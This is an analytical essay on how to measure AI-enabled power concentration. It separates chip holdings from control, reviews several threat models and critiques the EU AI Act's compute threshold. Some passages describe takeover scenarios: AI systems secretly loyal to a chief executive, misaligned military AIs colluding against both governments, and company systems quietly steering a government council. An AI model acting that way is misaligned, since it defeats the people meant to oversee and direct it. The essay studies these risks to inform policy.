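EU law can test the same company both for having power and for abusing it. When the company buys a competitor, the possibility of decisive influence is enough to bring the purchase under review. Once it is dominant, it breaks Article 102 only by abusing its position. The difference is reasonable, because a review takes some of an innocent buyer's time and money, whereas a fine for being successful would punish a firm that had done nothing wrong. The Digital Markets Act of 2022 moves closer to what republicans would want by imposing duties on the largest online platforms because of their position, whether or not they have abused it.

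A regulator that doesn't have to prove misuse still has to find out who can get their way. In December 2023, after OpenAI's board had failed to keep Altman out, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority began to examine whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI. After 15 months, it concluded that Microsoft had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019, but that this influence had not become actual control. It took into account that OpenAI had recently become less dependent on Microsoft for compute.

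## What do current threat models track?

When the UK's competition authority examined Microsoft's influence over OpenAI, both companies existed and had already signed contracts. People who write threat models about AI-enabled power concentration have to make similar judgements about future companies, governments and AI systems. They also disagree about what would count as power concentration. For some, it would be enough that a few people could get their way on everything important. Others would wait until those people had used their position against everyone else, and others worry about results that nobody wanted.

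### A definition that requires someone to use power

Stead and Hobbs build on Weber's definition of power to define extreme AI-driven power concentration. In their definition, AI enables a few actors to acquire power, those actors use it to disempower most people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

Stead and Hobbs's definition requires that someone use power to disempower people, which counts as exercising it. They include this requirement because they think AI-derived power does no harm until someone exercises it. Their examples include coups, mass surveillance, censorship, and a company that dictates terms to governments that can't manage without its models. A company that could do all of these things but did none would fall outside the definition. Pettit would say that it was already wronging the people under its power.

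Stead and Hobbs's one-sentence version of the definition is looser. It only requires the actor to acquire "sufficient power" to disempower a majority, and an actor could hold that power for years without using it. Some of their examples of disempowerment don't involve exercising power either. In one, AI replaces so much labour that most people lose their income. Thousands of employers could cause this by each replacing a few workers, even if none of them wanted most people to be poor. In another, a single country's economy grows far larger than all the others, which might happen just because the country is good at building robots.

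Their statistics measure holdings, namely shares of chip sales, chip manufacturing and compute. They use these to illustrate how a few actors might acquire power, and they don't claim that Nvidia could disempower anybody. They also recognise that AI may give an advantage only when combined with something else, such as the security service of a government that wants to repress its citizens. But they give precise percentages only for chips and compute, so readers have to guess the other factors that determine how close the world is to the danger.

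Most of what Stead and Hobbs list under entrenchment is power in Weber's sense. Leaders no longer need generals or senior executives who might remove them, workers and soldiers have no labour to withhold, and societies can't function without the AI systems. Each of these makes resistance less likely to succeed, whether or not anyone has abused their position yet. Entrenchment could therefore come before any abuse. A president whose army already consists of loyal robots has less to fear from attempting a coup than one who has to automate the army afterwards.

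### From getting things done to getting one's way

Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, distinguishes "the power to get stuff done" from political power, which most discussions of chips do not do. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. With enough AI workers, a few people could carry out projects of that size without having to persuade a large staff that the work was a good idea.

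Weber defines power as the ability to get one's way even if others resist, so being able to get things done is only part of it. An AI workforce might design a bridge in an afternoon and still not get permission to build it. Hadshar accepts that very good AI "doesn't automatically put you in charge of key institutions", and describes three ways it could lead to such control. People could use AI to seize an institution, for example through a military coup. They could become rich enough to influence institutions easily or bypass them. Or they could make it harder for everyone else to understand what was happening and organise against it. The experts Hadshar consulted disagree about which of these matters most, and each makes the others easier.

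The economic route includes the case where holdings alone come closest to being enough. A company or country that keeps growing faster than the rest of the world eventually owns almost everything. If it started with half of world output and grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would have 99% after about 20 years. If it started with 1%, which is more than any company has today, it would take about 40 years.

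Outgrowing the rest of the world would take a long time, and others are unlikely to do nothing while it happens. Hadshar lists several conditions for it. The actor would have to start with more than half of world output, give up some gains from trade, keep its technology from spreading, and accept the risk that a faction inside it might later outgrow the rest. A government could interfere with most of these conditions long before the actor succeeded.

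Hadshar also describes a fictional company, Apex AI. In 2029 its models become as good as human scientists at AI research. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a council of nine officials and executives, and Apex gets three of the seats. By 2032 the president wants to block a merger that would give Apex and its main rival 60% of American AI compute between them. The council's economic models, which run on Apex's systems, predict economic collapse if the merger doesn't go ahead, and the president's proposal to block it fails. By 2035 the executives could openly take over the council, but they don't need to, because their systems already steer its decisions.

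If Apex's three members on the nine-seat council voted together, Apex would have strong voting power by Penrose's measure, even before its systems began to slant the advice. Suppose the council needs five votes and the other six members vote independently and at random. Apex's bloc decides the result whenever two, three or four of the other six vote yes, which happens in 50 of the 64 possible combinations, or 78% of the time.

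Someone watching for a coup would find no sign of one in this story. The executives exercise their power constantly, but through forecasts and risk assessments that look like technical work. To detect it, an observer would have to ask whether the council would have decided differently if Apex had wanted something else, which is the comparison Nagel recommended. Elections and offices could remain in place throughout. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes the possible result as a handful of people "de facto controlling the political decisions that matter".

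The sociologist Michael Mann divides the sources of social power into ideological, economic, military and political ones, which offers a broader way to look for conversion. People can use one source to gain another, as when a rich man pays for a candidate's campaign, but often they can't. The candidate may lose, and a singer with 100 million fans has no authority over soldiers.

Economic, military, political and ideological power each currently depend on large numbers of people, and AI could change that. People earn roughly $50 trillion a year for their work, about half of world output, and some of this would go to the owners of AI systems if those systems did the work. Armies would need fewer soldiers and ministries fewer officials, and AI systems could do more of the persuading that newspapers, churches and party activists do now. Political power may well be the last to change, because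 money, weapons and influence over opinion all help people to get it.

Mann's scheme leads an analyst to look at much more than chips, including at how one source of power is converted into another and where that conversion can fail. But it gives no probability that the conversion will succeed, and it includes political power as both a source and the result. An analyst can therefore easily argue in a circle, saying that a government prevails because it has political power when the only evidence of that power is that it prevailed.

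### Could a company get past its government?

The accounts so far describe how power might become concentrated but don't estimate how likely that is. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), which appeared in Forethought's newsletter in November, estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future.

That figure is conditional on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, arriving this century, and on AI systems reliably doing what the people controlling them intend. Anyone who doubts either condition would get a lower number. For example, if superintelligence has a 60% chance of arriving and reliable obedience then has a 50% chance, these scenarios contribute 0.6 × 0.5 × 23%, or about 7%. Power might also become extremely concentrated in other circumstances, so this isn't an estimate of the whole risk.

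Heads of government account for most of the 23%. In one of the two likeliest routes, an autocratic state pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI. In the other, a democracy's leader joins forces with a top AI company. Routes led by the head of an AI company come to only about 8%, mainly because, as nonplus argues, officials in the company's country would notice its growing power and could intervene.

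Companies own most of the chips and have the best models, while the US government has few of either, yet nonplus considers heads of government the greater danger. The forecast therefore ranks them by one person's estimate of their power rather than by their holdings. It also assumes that AI systems are perfectly obedient, but nonplus thinks a company's holdings would often still not be enough, because other people could intervene.

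The estimates are rough. They combine gut feelings with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings, though about narrower questions. Breaking a question up helps readers see where they disagree, but the errors multiply. In an invented example, a company has a 40% chance of getting far ahead, its head then has a 40% chance of trying to take control, and the attempt has a 50% chance of getting past the government. The result is 8%. If each guess is 10 percentage points too high, the right answer is below 4%, and if each is 10 points too low, it is 15%. This is one reason nonplus gives wide ranges, and the difference between 23% and, say, 15% shouldn't be given much weight.

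Cotra (2026) is more worried about companies. *Could a company overpower nations?* begins with the idea that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals who drive. Software developers already use AI to find and fix weaknesses that other people's AI could exploit. Auditors may need it to detect AI-assisted fraud, and armies may need it to defend against other armies' AI.

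Cotra argues that the few months now separating the leading AI companies could become much more important once AI does most AI research. If research then went ten times as fast, a company with a three-month lead would be 30 months ahead at the old pace. Its AI might be so much better that no rival's system could defend anyone against it, and the police and the army would have to rely on that company. The company could sell them systems secretly loyal to its chief executive, or sell them nothing and use its own AI to develop weapons.

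A government in this position would be like the firm with no substitute for its hosted model, except that it would lose its defences instead of some income. In February 2026, by contrast, the president could order agencies to drop Anthropic's Claude because they could buy from other companies. If there had been no other usable model, the order would have harmed the government at least as much as it harmed Anthropic.

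Cotra and nonplus disagree less than they seem to. Cotra describes what a company could do after it had left everyone else behind, while nonplus also considers what the government would do before then, when the state has a big advantage. But officials have to notice in time, and a company can hide a capable model more easily than a data centre. Australia's government heard about the Medicare break-in more than two months after it happened.

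The speed of AI research would also affect the estimates. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that research suddenly becomes very fast, and companies can get past their governments only if it does. An overall 8% chance of companies getting past their governments would then mean a 32% chance in the fast case and none otherwise. Cotra, who is writing about the fast case, could be right to be alarmed even if nonplus's average is correct.

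A reader posting as Linch replied to Cotra that the government would more likely nationalise AI companies in whole or part, with the White House deciding how their models behave and when they are released. This resembles nonplus's route in which a head of government works with a company, though the company might have little choice. Linch's scenario seems more plausible than a company defeating the army, given how quickly the US government turned to the Defense Production Act in its dispute with Anthropic.

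Cotra considers keeping several companies level with one another, but thinks this would be hard to arrange and would leave each of them less time for safety. The essay proposes two other remedies:

1. AI companies would have to sell outsiders access to any model they use internally.
2. They would have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive or anybody else from secretly training them to do something different.

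Forcing companies to sell their internal models would prevent their staff from having much better models than everyone else, but it conflicts with keeping dangerous models away from criminals. Anthropic's pause on releasing new models would break such a rule if its staff kept using one of them. The rule would also do little about compute. A company that sold its best model to everyone would still be well ahead if it kept enough chips to run ten times as many copies as any customer.

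Training models to obey the law leaves a company's holdings in place but limits what its leaders can do with them. Cotra points out that both remedies need an outside body to check that companies comply. That body would probably be part of the government or answer to it, and Hadshar warns that more government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. By nonplus's estimates, a seizure of power by officials is the larger risk.

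### When nobody takes the power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) differs from threat models in which somebody gains power. It argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without anyone setting out to take it. In its view, these institutions have served human interests reasonably well only because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things. If machines become better and cheaper at nearly everything, the institutions will lose this reason to look after people.

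If a school programme costs a government $1 billion and raises its pupils' future wages by $4 billion, a 30% tax rate returns $1.2 billion, so the government should approve it on financial grounds alone. If AI did most of the work and the programme raised wages by only $0.5 billion, the government would get back $150 million. The programme might be just as good for the children, but it would have to compete for money with data centres that do pay for themselves.

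Nobody in this example tries to disempower the pupils or their parents, and the people who make the decisions may have little choice. An employer who keeps human staff out of kindness loses customers to one who doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues expect people who resist such pressures to be replaced by people who give in to them. A chief executive could therefore own a million chips and have almost no power over whether the company keeps replacing its staff, because an executive who tried to stop would lose the job. A list of holdings could be especially misleading here, because it would show who owned the machines and suggest that the owners were choosing the result.

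Voters could still object, and a parliament could tax AI profits and fund schools whether or not the schools paid for themselves. Norway has remained a democracy with large oil revenues, although it also taxes ordinary wages and needs its people to work. Kulveit and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that the pressures reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people would use their money to influence politicians and public opinion, which would make the replacement harder to stop. This explains how democratic resistance could fail, but not how often it would. It also brings back some deliberate use of power, since lobbying is generally intentional.

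*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that one party can lose control without another gaining it. It cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of business use of language models through APIs. If one of these companies' models failed, thousands of businesses could lose control of their work at the same time, and the provider would have lost control too.

Under Weber's definition, when a company and the government want opposite things, their chances of success don't have to add up to 100%, because something neither wanted may happen instead. Cotra gives an extreme example in which the AI systems of the American and Chinese armies are both misaligned and cooperate against both governments. Each government would have a formidable army only until it gave an order the AI systems would not carry out.

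### What each account would count

The accounts differ most about a case in which a few people have enormous power and do nothing with it.

| Account | What it is mainly about | When a case would count |
|---|---|---|
| Stead and Hobbs | Exercise, with holdings as the evidence | Someone has used AI to disempower most people, for good |
| Forethought, on coups | Exercise, and what makes it easier | A small group seizes power |
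| 80,000 Hours | Power, and how people get it from AI | A small group can make all the important decisions |
| nonplus | Power | Fewer than 25 people control the future |
| Cotra | Power that comes from others' dependence | The state can't defend itself without one company |
| Mann's scheme, applied to AI | Holdings of four kinds, and conversion | No fixed point |
| Kulveit and colleagues | An outcome nobody intended | People have lost their influence, whoever gained |

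The boundaries aren't sharp. "Controlling the future" could mean that 25 people decide everything, or only that they could if they chose to. Hadshar notes that gradual disempowerment overlaps heavily with the concentration of power among people, since the same pressures might leave either a few people or no one in charge.

Several of these accounts also share authors or advisers. Hadshar wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, co-wrote Forethought's report on coups and commented on a draft by Stead and Hobbs. Forethought's newsletter carried the forecast. Their agreement that a few people with obedient AI could do without everyone else's cooperation is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from four separate groups.

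None of the accounts treats a large share of the world's chips as a catastrophe in itself. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that concentrated power alone doesn't establish either a catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, and that each later step needs its own evidence. Someone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how important decisions pass to AI systems or the people behind them, why others lose the ability to influence those decisions, and why they can never regain it. If they can still vote the leaders out, change supplier or return the work to humans, the loss may be serious but it isn't permanent.

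However, their definition fits AI takeover better than rule by a small group. They define permanent disempowerment as *humanity* losing its influence over the long-term course of civilisation. If 25 people controlled the future, humanity would arguably still have that influence through them, even though the other eight billion people would have none.

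## Should threat models track holdings and control separately, and how?

At the end of 2025, Anthropic was using computing power equal to about 1.2 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Like OpenAI, it rented almost all of this. A threat model based on chip ownership would give little weight to these two developers but would rank Oracle, which rents out such computing power, among the world's five most worrying companies.

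Listing users instead of owners would include OpenAI and Anthropic but still omit those who get their way without using many chips, such as the president and the European Commission. An order from the president made some federal agencies drop Claude the same day. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

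### What a list of holdings gets wrong

An official who treats every large stock of chips as a threat may spend a year investigating a company that uses most of its chips to recommend videos. If the same official assumes that small stocks are safe, they will overlook a minister who owns few chips but rents a model and has obedient staff.

The threats from the company and the minister also require different remedies. Governments can limit what people hold through export licences, merger reviews or a cap on how many chips one company may own. They can restrict how people use it by requiring a second signature, letting outsiders read the logs, or allowing a court to suspend an order. Making the company sell half its chips wouldn't restrain the minister, who owns none, and requiring a judge's approval for police operations wouldn't stop the company from buying up the chips its rivals need.

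Stead and Hobbs want to choose remedies by asking which would work against an actor acquiring power, which against the actor using it to disempower people, and which against the actor entrenching it. But they count both access to chips and an actual advantage over other people as "acquisition", and a remedy can easily affect one without the other.

How much a limit on chips achieves depends on the AI ability it is meant to restrict. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) separates abilities for which improvement always helps from abilities that matter only up to some threshold. Trading against other traders is probably the first kind, since the better system keeps winning. Finding a particular flaw in a bank's software is probably the second, because a system that can already find it gains nothing from improving further. When improvement always helps, a company or country that can keep raising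 its spending can stay ahead, and export controls can keep a rival behind. Export controls only delay a rival when the ability has a threshold, because better chips and training methods eventually let the rival reach it.

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, a rival can afford only 10²⁴, and progress triples what the same money buys each year. The rival will have the ability in a little over four years. That delay may be very valuable, but only if somebody uses it to prepare other protections.

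Sienicki and Sienicki point out that spreading chips more widely isn't automatically safe either, because it's unclear who could monitor so many capable systems. They think the consequences of either arrangement depend on whether people can contest decisions and hold decision-makers to account. Limits on holdings also give power to whoever enforces them. An official who decides which data centres may serve Chinese companies owns no chips, but every data-centre operator has a reason to stay on good terms with that official.

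### Two accounts are one too few

Suppose a company could get any safety rule withdrawn, but no government has yet proposed one it dislikes. A record of its holdings would list its chips, while a record of its control over outcomes would be empty because it has not yet opposed a rule. Neither would show that the company would defeat a rule it opposed, which is the most important fact for a threat model to include.

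This is a good objection to tracking only holdings and control. The answer is to keep a third account, of power itself. Its entries have to be estimates, each about a named matter, but an analyst can break an estimate into parts that evidence does bear on:

Power = P(keeps access) × P(systems and staff carry out the order | access) × P(resistance fails | both)

In an invented example, the owner of a large group of data centres and a country's interior minister each want to postpone a national election by a year. The owner would almost certainly keep its chips throughout the attempt, but half expects its engineers or AI systems to refuse. Even if they obeyed, the courts and police would probably stop the attempt. The minister rents a model from a foreign provider that might well cut off the service, but the minister's officials, including the police, are used to taking orders.

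| Who tries | Keeps access | Order carried out | Resistance fails | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.095 |
| Minister, as tenant | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Owner, with more obedient systems | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Owner and minister together | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The tenant has almost three times the owner's power over the election. If the owner replaces its doubtful engineers with AI systems that nearly always obey, the owner's power roughly doubles, to about 0.18, without buying any chips. An analyst who tracked only holdings would miss this change.

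If the two combine the owner's secure access with the minister's staff and police, as in the last row, they have a 51% chance, which is more than the sum of their separate chances. This is one reason to take seriously nonplus's route in which a head of government joins forces with an AI company. It also means that an analyst can't work out the danger from a coalition by adding up its members' scores.

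Different remedies change different columns. If a new law required the provider to suspend the minister's service whenever a court asked, and this cut the minister's chance of keeping access from 0.5 to 0.2, the minister's power would fall from 0.27 to about 0.11. Forcing the owner to sell half its chips would not reduce its power if the other half were enough for the plan.

How dangerous an actor is depends on both its power and how likely it is to try to use it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the owner attempts to postpone the election and a 1% chance that the minister does. The chance that the owner tries and succeeds is then 0.10 × 0.095, or nearly 1%, while the minister's is 0.01 × 0.27, or about 0.3%. The owner is therefore more dangerous, despite having less power. Pettit would still object to the minister's power, whatever the chance of an attempt.

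The chance of an attempt also changes with power. If more obedient systems embolden the owner and double its chance of trying, the danger becomes 0.20 × 0.18, or about 3.6%, nearly four times what it was, still with the same chips.

The model treats AI as essential, but the minister would still have the police after losing access to the AI. If the minister had a 10% chance of success without AI, total power would be 0.27 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.32. The model also leaves out people who give in before anybody asks. A court that expected the minister to win might itself find a reason to postpone the election, and no attempt would take place. The model covers only one attempt, though a minister who succeeds once may find the second easier. It also leaves out how bad the result would be, and the possibility that AI systems would use the opportunity to do something neither plotter wanted.

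The inputs are also uncertain. If each of the minister's three figures could be wrong by 0.1, the result lies between 0.16 and 0.42. The owner's range is about 0.03 to 0.18, which slightly overlaps the minister's. The figures are more useful for finding which chance matters most than for ranking actors with similar scores.

### Why not just count chips?

Chips are countable, but the rest of the formula is partly guesswork. Governments have another reason to prefer chips. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that they still organise AI policy around compute because it suits the export controls they already know how to enforce. Researchers had found that models improved quite predictably as developers increased model size, data and compute, which made compute look decisive. The American policy scholar Ben Buchanan argued that compute gave the United States an especially lasting advantage, because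 only a few suppliers make advanced chips and a government can control their export.

Chip controls are easy to enforce, which is a good reason to use them, but that doesn't show that whoever holds the chips can get what they want. Chip counts are also less exact than they seem. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100s' worth of compute at the end of 2025. The range is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other work. OpenAI's range falls entirely inside DeepMind's, so nobody outside the two companies can be sure which had more.

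A count of holdings is still worth keeping, as long as it isn't labeled "power". The side with more resources won most of the wars Arreguín-Toft studied, and Beckley predicted winners more accurately by measuring resources better.

Another objection is that by the time anyone sees power exercised, it may be too late to respond. A successful coup is strong evidence that somebody had the power to carry one out, but that evidence comes too late to help prevent it. This would be a serious problem for an analyst who relied on exercise alone. An analyst who also has an account of power can use smaller episodes as early evidence. A company that hopes to dictate to a government will probably have dictated to some customers first, and an official who intends to ignore a court's ruling on an election may already have ignored one on a minor matter.

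A secretly loyal AI system might give no such warning, and its past behaviour would make it look safe. In that case, the only useful evidence would come from inspecting the system and the people who trained it, which is a reason to estimate the second factor directly instead of inferring it from a lack of past incidents.

Quiet compliance, such as contractors dropping Claude because they know what the Department of War would like, is harder to measure, but an analyst could estimate it by comparing firms. Suppose 30% of contractors with Department work drop Claude for their other business too, while only 10% of similar firms without such work drop it. If the Department would prefer them to drop it, the 20-point difference is a rough estimate of its power over a choice it never mentioned. The firms might differ in other ways, and somebody would have to persuade them to answer honestly, but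 a careful survey could find influence that a list of lawsuits would miss.

The last objection is that separate accounts will soon be pointless, because very capable AI will let owners do whatever their chips allow. If so, the change will appear first in the account of power, as it did when the owner in the example replaced its engineers. An analyst who had merged the accounts couldn't tell when the gap between holdings and power had closed, or for which owners. The gap may also never close completely. Perfectly obedient systems would raise the second factor to 1, but the owner in the example would still have a power of only 0.95 × 0.20, or 0.19, for as long as the courts and police can resist.

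### What to record, and where the data are

A usable set of accounts might look like this:

| Account | What to record | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Holdings | Chips owned, chips used, and how many are free for something new | Epoch AI's estimates of owners and users, to the end of 2025; little on spare chips |
| Power: revocability | Who can withdraw access, how fast, and at what cost to themselves | A few contracts in court records and company filings; most are private |
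| Power: substitutes | The next best option, and what switching would cost | Good public estimates of how far open models lag; hardly anything on switching costs |
| Power: vetoes | Every person or body whose refusal would stop an order | Laws and company charters; very little on what happens in practice |
| Power: obedience | How often systems and staff carry out a disputed order | Some laboratory tests and published incidents |
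| Exercise | What each side wanted, what it threatened, and what it got | Court records and news reports; apparently no systematic collection |

"Tenant" is too broad a category because some tenants can lose access much more easily than others. The minister had an even chance of losing access, but OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI, so it keeps the same chips for years. For most purposes its first factor is probably close to an owner's. A small firm that pays month by month for hosted access is in a much weaker position, though a list of renters would include both. A regulator could tell them apart by requiring companies to report their notice periods, without making them publish prices.

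The list of vetoes should include only people who could really refuse. Three directors who each depend on the chief executive for their jobs may count as one veto or none. An analyst could ask when any of them last refused and what happened afterwards. For an AI system, the analyst could ask who could retrain the model after a refusal and how long that would take.

Threat models should also record a company's total compute separately from the compute it has free. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and serving its users, so it couldn't redirect all 1.7 million H100s without cutting off its customers. At present, only the companies themselves could say how many chips they have free.

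The account of how power is exercised is the easiest to improve. Someone could keep a register of disputes over AI and record, before each one ends, how likely each side is to get what it has asked for. The outcomes would then show how accurate these estimates of power were. Forecasters score such estimates by their average squared error, where lower is better. Suppose an analyst gives three demands chances of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the first succeeds. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.09, which average about 0.16, better than the 0.25 the analyst would score by giving every demand a chance of 0.5.

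A register like this could also test whether separate accounts of holdings and control are useful. One group of forecasters would see only the holdings, while another would also see the contracts, substitutes and vetoes. If the first group predicted the outcomes of fifty disputes just as well, the extra accounts wouldn't be worth the trouble. The register would still miss demands that nobody dared to make, so it would need the surveys too.

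### The AI Power Disparity Index

Five researchers proposed an AI Power Disparity Index in 2025. They haven't collected data for it yet, but the design goes well beyond counting chips. For any two actors, A and B, it would record six things, most of them taken from Dahl:

1. A's bases, meaning the resources A could use.
2. The means by which A could use them.
3. The scope, or which of B's choices A could affect.
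4. The degree, or how much A could change the probability of each choice.
5. What it would cost A to influence B.
6. What it would cost B to comply or refuse.

When a provider rents its model to a firm, the base might be the model and the means might be a threat to close the firm's account. The scope might include a competing product the firm is planning, and the degree would be how much the threat lowers the chance that the firm launches it. How much refusing would hurt the firm depends on what other model it could switch to.

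This design separates holdings from power and treats power as a relation between particular actors, as Weber did. The designers warn that a single number for an actor's total power over everyone would be misleading, though they leave room for combining the scores.

Its treatment of unused power is less clear. The designers say they will focus on "episodic power", meaning power in use, as distinct from capacities an actor has whether or not it uses them. Taken literally, this would leave out the company that could get any safety rule withdrawn. But the degree of power in their list is a conditional probability, which can describe a threat nobody has made. They also define influence by what A wants, as Nagel recommended, but take their measure of degree from Dahl. If a firm gives in before A acts, the definition would count that as influence, but the measure might miss it. Asking experts what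 B would do if A had no preference would solve much of this.

The index would begin with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments. That may be enough for a general picture of society, but one company could overtake all the other companies without changing the technology sector's total. The index would also treat the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War as one between "technology" and "government", although neither group acted as a unit. The designers say the final version could split the technology sector into perhaps ten actors. For a threat model about very small groups, it would also need to identify who inside each company or government can give orders.

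Their own first assessment also shows how easily an analyst reverts to measuring holdings. They conclude that the technology sector is gaining power, but they cite three changes in bases: cheaper hardware, growing private investment and the wide availability of capable models. Cheaper hardware and widely available models might just as well weaken the leading companies by giving their customers more alternatives.

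The designers recommend filling in the scores with the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Anonymity helps because some of the experts would depend on others in the group for jobs or research money. But experts know mostly what the public knows, and if they judge power by chip counts and famous court cases, the index will repeat that information in a form that looks more precise. The register of forecasts would be a good check on the experts' judgments.

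*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) would add some AI systems to the list of actors, alongside people, the state and enterprises. The claim is about how the systems function, not whether they are conscious. For most purposes, the question of whether systems carry out orders already covers this, and listing systems separately might let their designers avoid blame. A separate entry would be needed if a system regularly got its way against its operators.

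### Europe's line at 10²⁵ operations

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them for serious dangers and report serious incidents, among other special duties. The current text, reproduced in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* with amendments up to July 27, 2026, still presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in total.

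This measures what a developer once did with its chips, not how many it holds. An H100 performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so one chip would take about 290,000 days to reach the threshold. A company that rented 10,000 chips would cross it in a month, and its model would get the same presumption as one from OpenAI, which would cross it in about four hours if it could put all of its 1.7 million chips on one job.

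Legislators chose the threshold to identify risky models, not powerful companies, and it has advantages for that purpose. A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will take before training starts, while test results come only later. Epoch AI considers training compute a useful proxy for what models can do, because the two tend to rise together. According to Taylor Wessing, the Act also lets a provider over the threshold argue that its model poses no systemic risk because of the model's particular characteristics.

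But it produces both kinds of mistake when used as a guide to power. Epoch AI lists Inflection-2, one of the largest models of its day, right at the threshold. A few months after announcing the model, the start-up that trained it, Inflection AI, lost two of its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft.

Outsiders also find it hard to tell which models are over the threshold. Epoch AI's list, which ends around mid-2025, has 33 models that were probably over it and another 22 that probably weren't but couldn't be ruled out. When developers disclosed too little, Epoch often estimated training compute from test scores. When it tested this method on models whose training compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, took 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, but the estimate from its test scores was 1.5 × 10²⁵, which would wrongly put it over the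 threshold.

The threshold also becomes less selective over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, France and Germany pushed in 2025 for a higher threshold to spare their own companies, and experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission hadn't committed to doing so.

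Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but wouldn't make it a better measure of power. The Act's more promising provision lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or impact. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* sets out the criteria, which begin with the model's size, data and training compute and later include its reach. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

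Reach is much closer to power, because a provider can put pressure on people who depend on it. But it can put little pressure on 10,000 businesses that have three good alternatives, so adding the cost and time of switching to the systemic-risk criteria would help. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and the systemic-risk criteria among the items to leave for later.

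Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues criticise the Act for focusing on particular uses of AI, after developers have made the main design choices, more than on who controls the infrastructure. The threshold partly addresses this criticism because it applies to a model regardless of how people use it. But it counts only training compute, so it doesn't distinguish a company that can run a thousand copies of a model from one that can run ten million.

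Models that never go on sale are a bigger gap. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market, not those used for research, development or prototyping before that. A company that kept its best model for its own researchers might therefore stay outside these rules, no matter how much compute it used to train the model or how many copies it ran.
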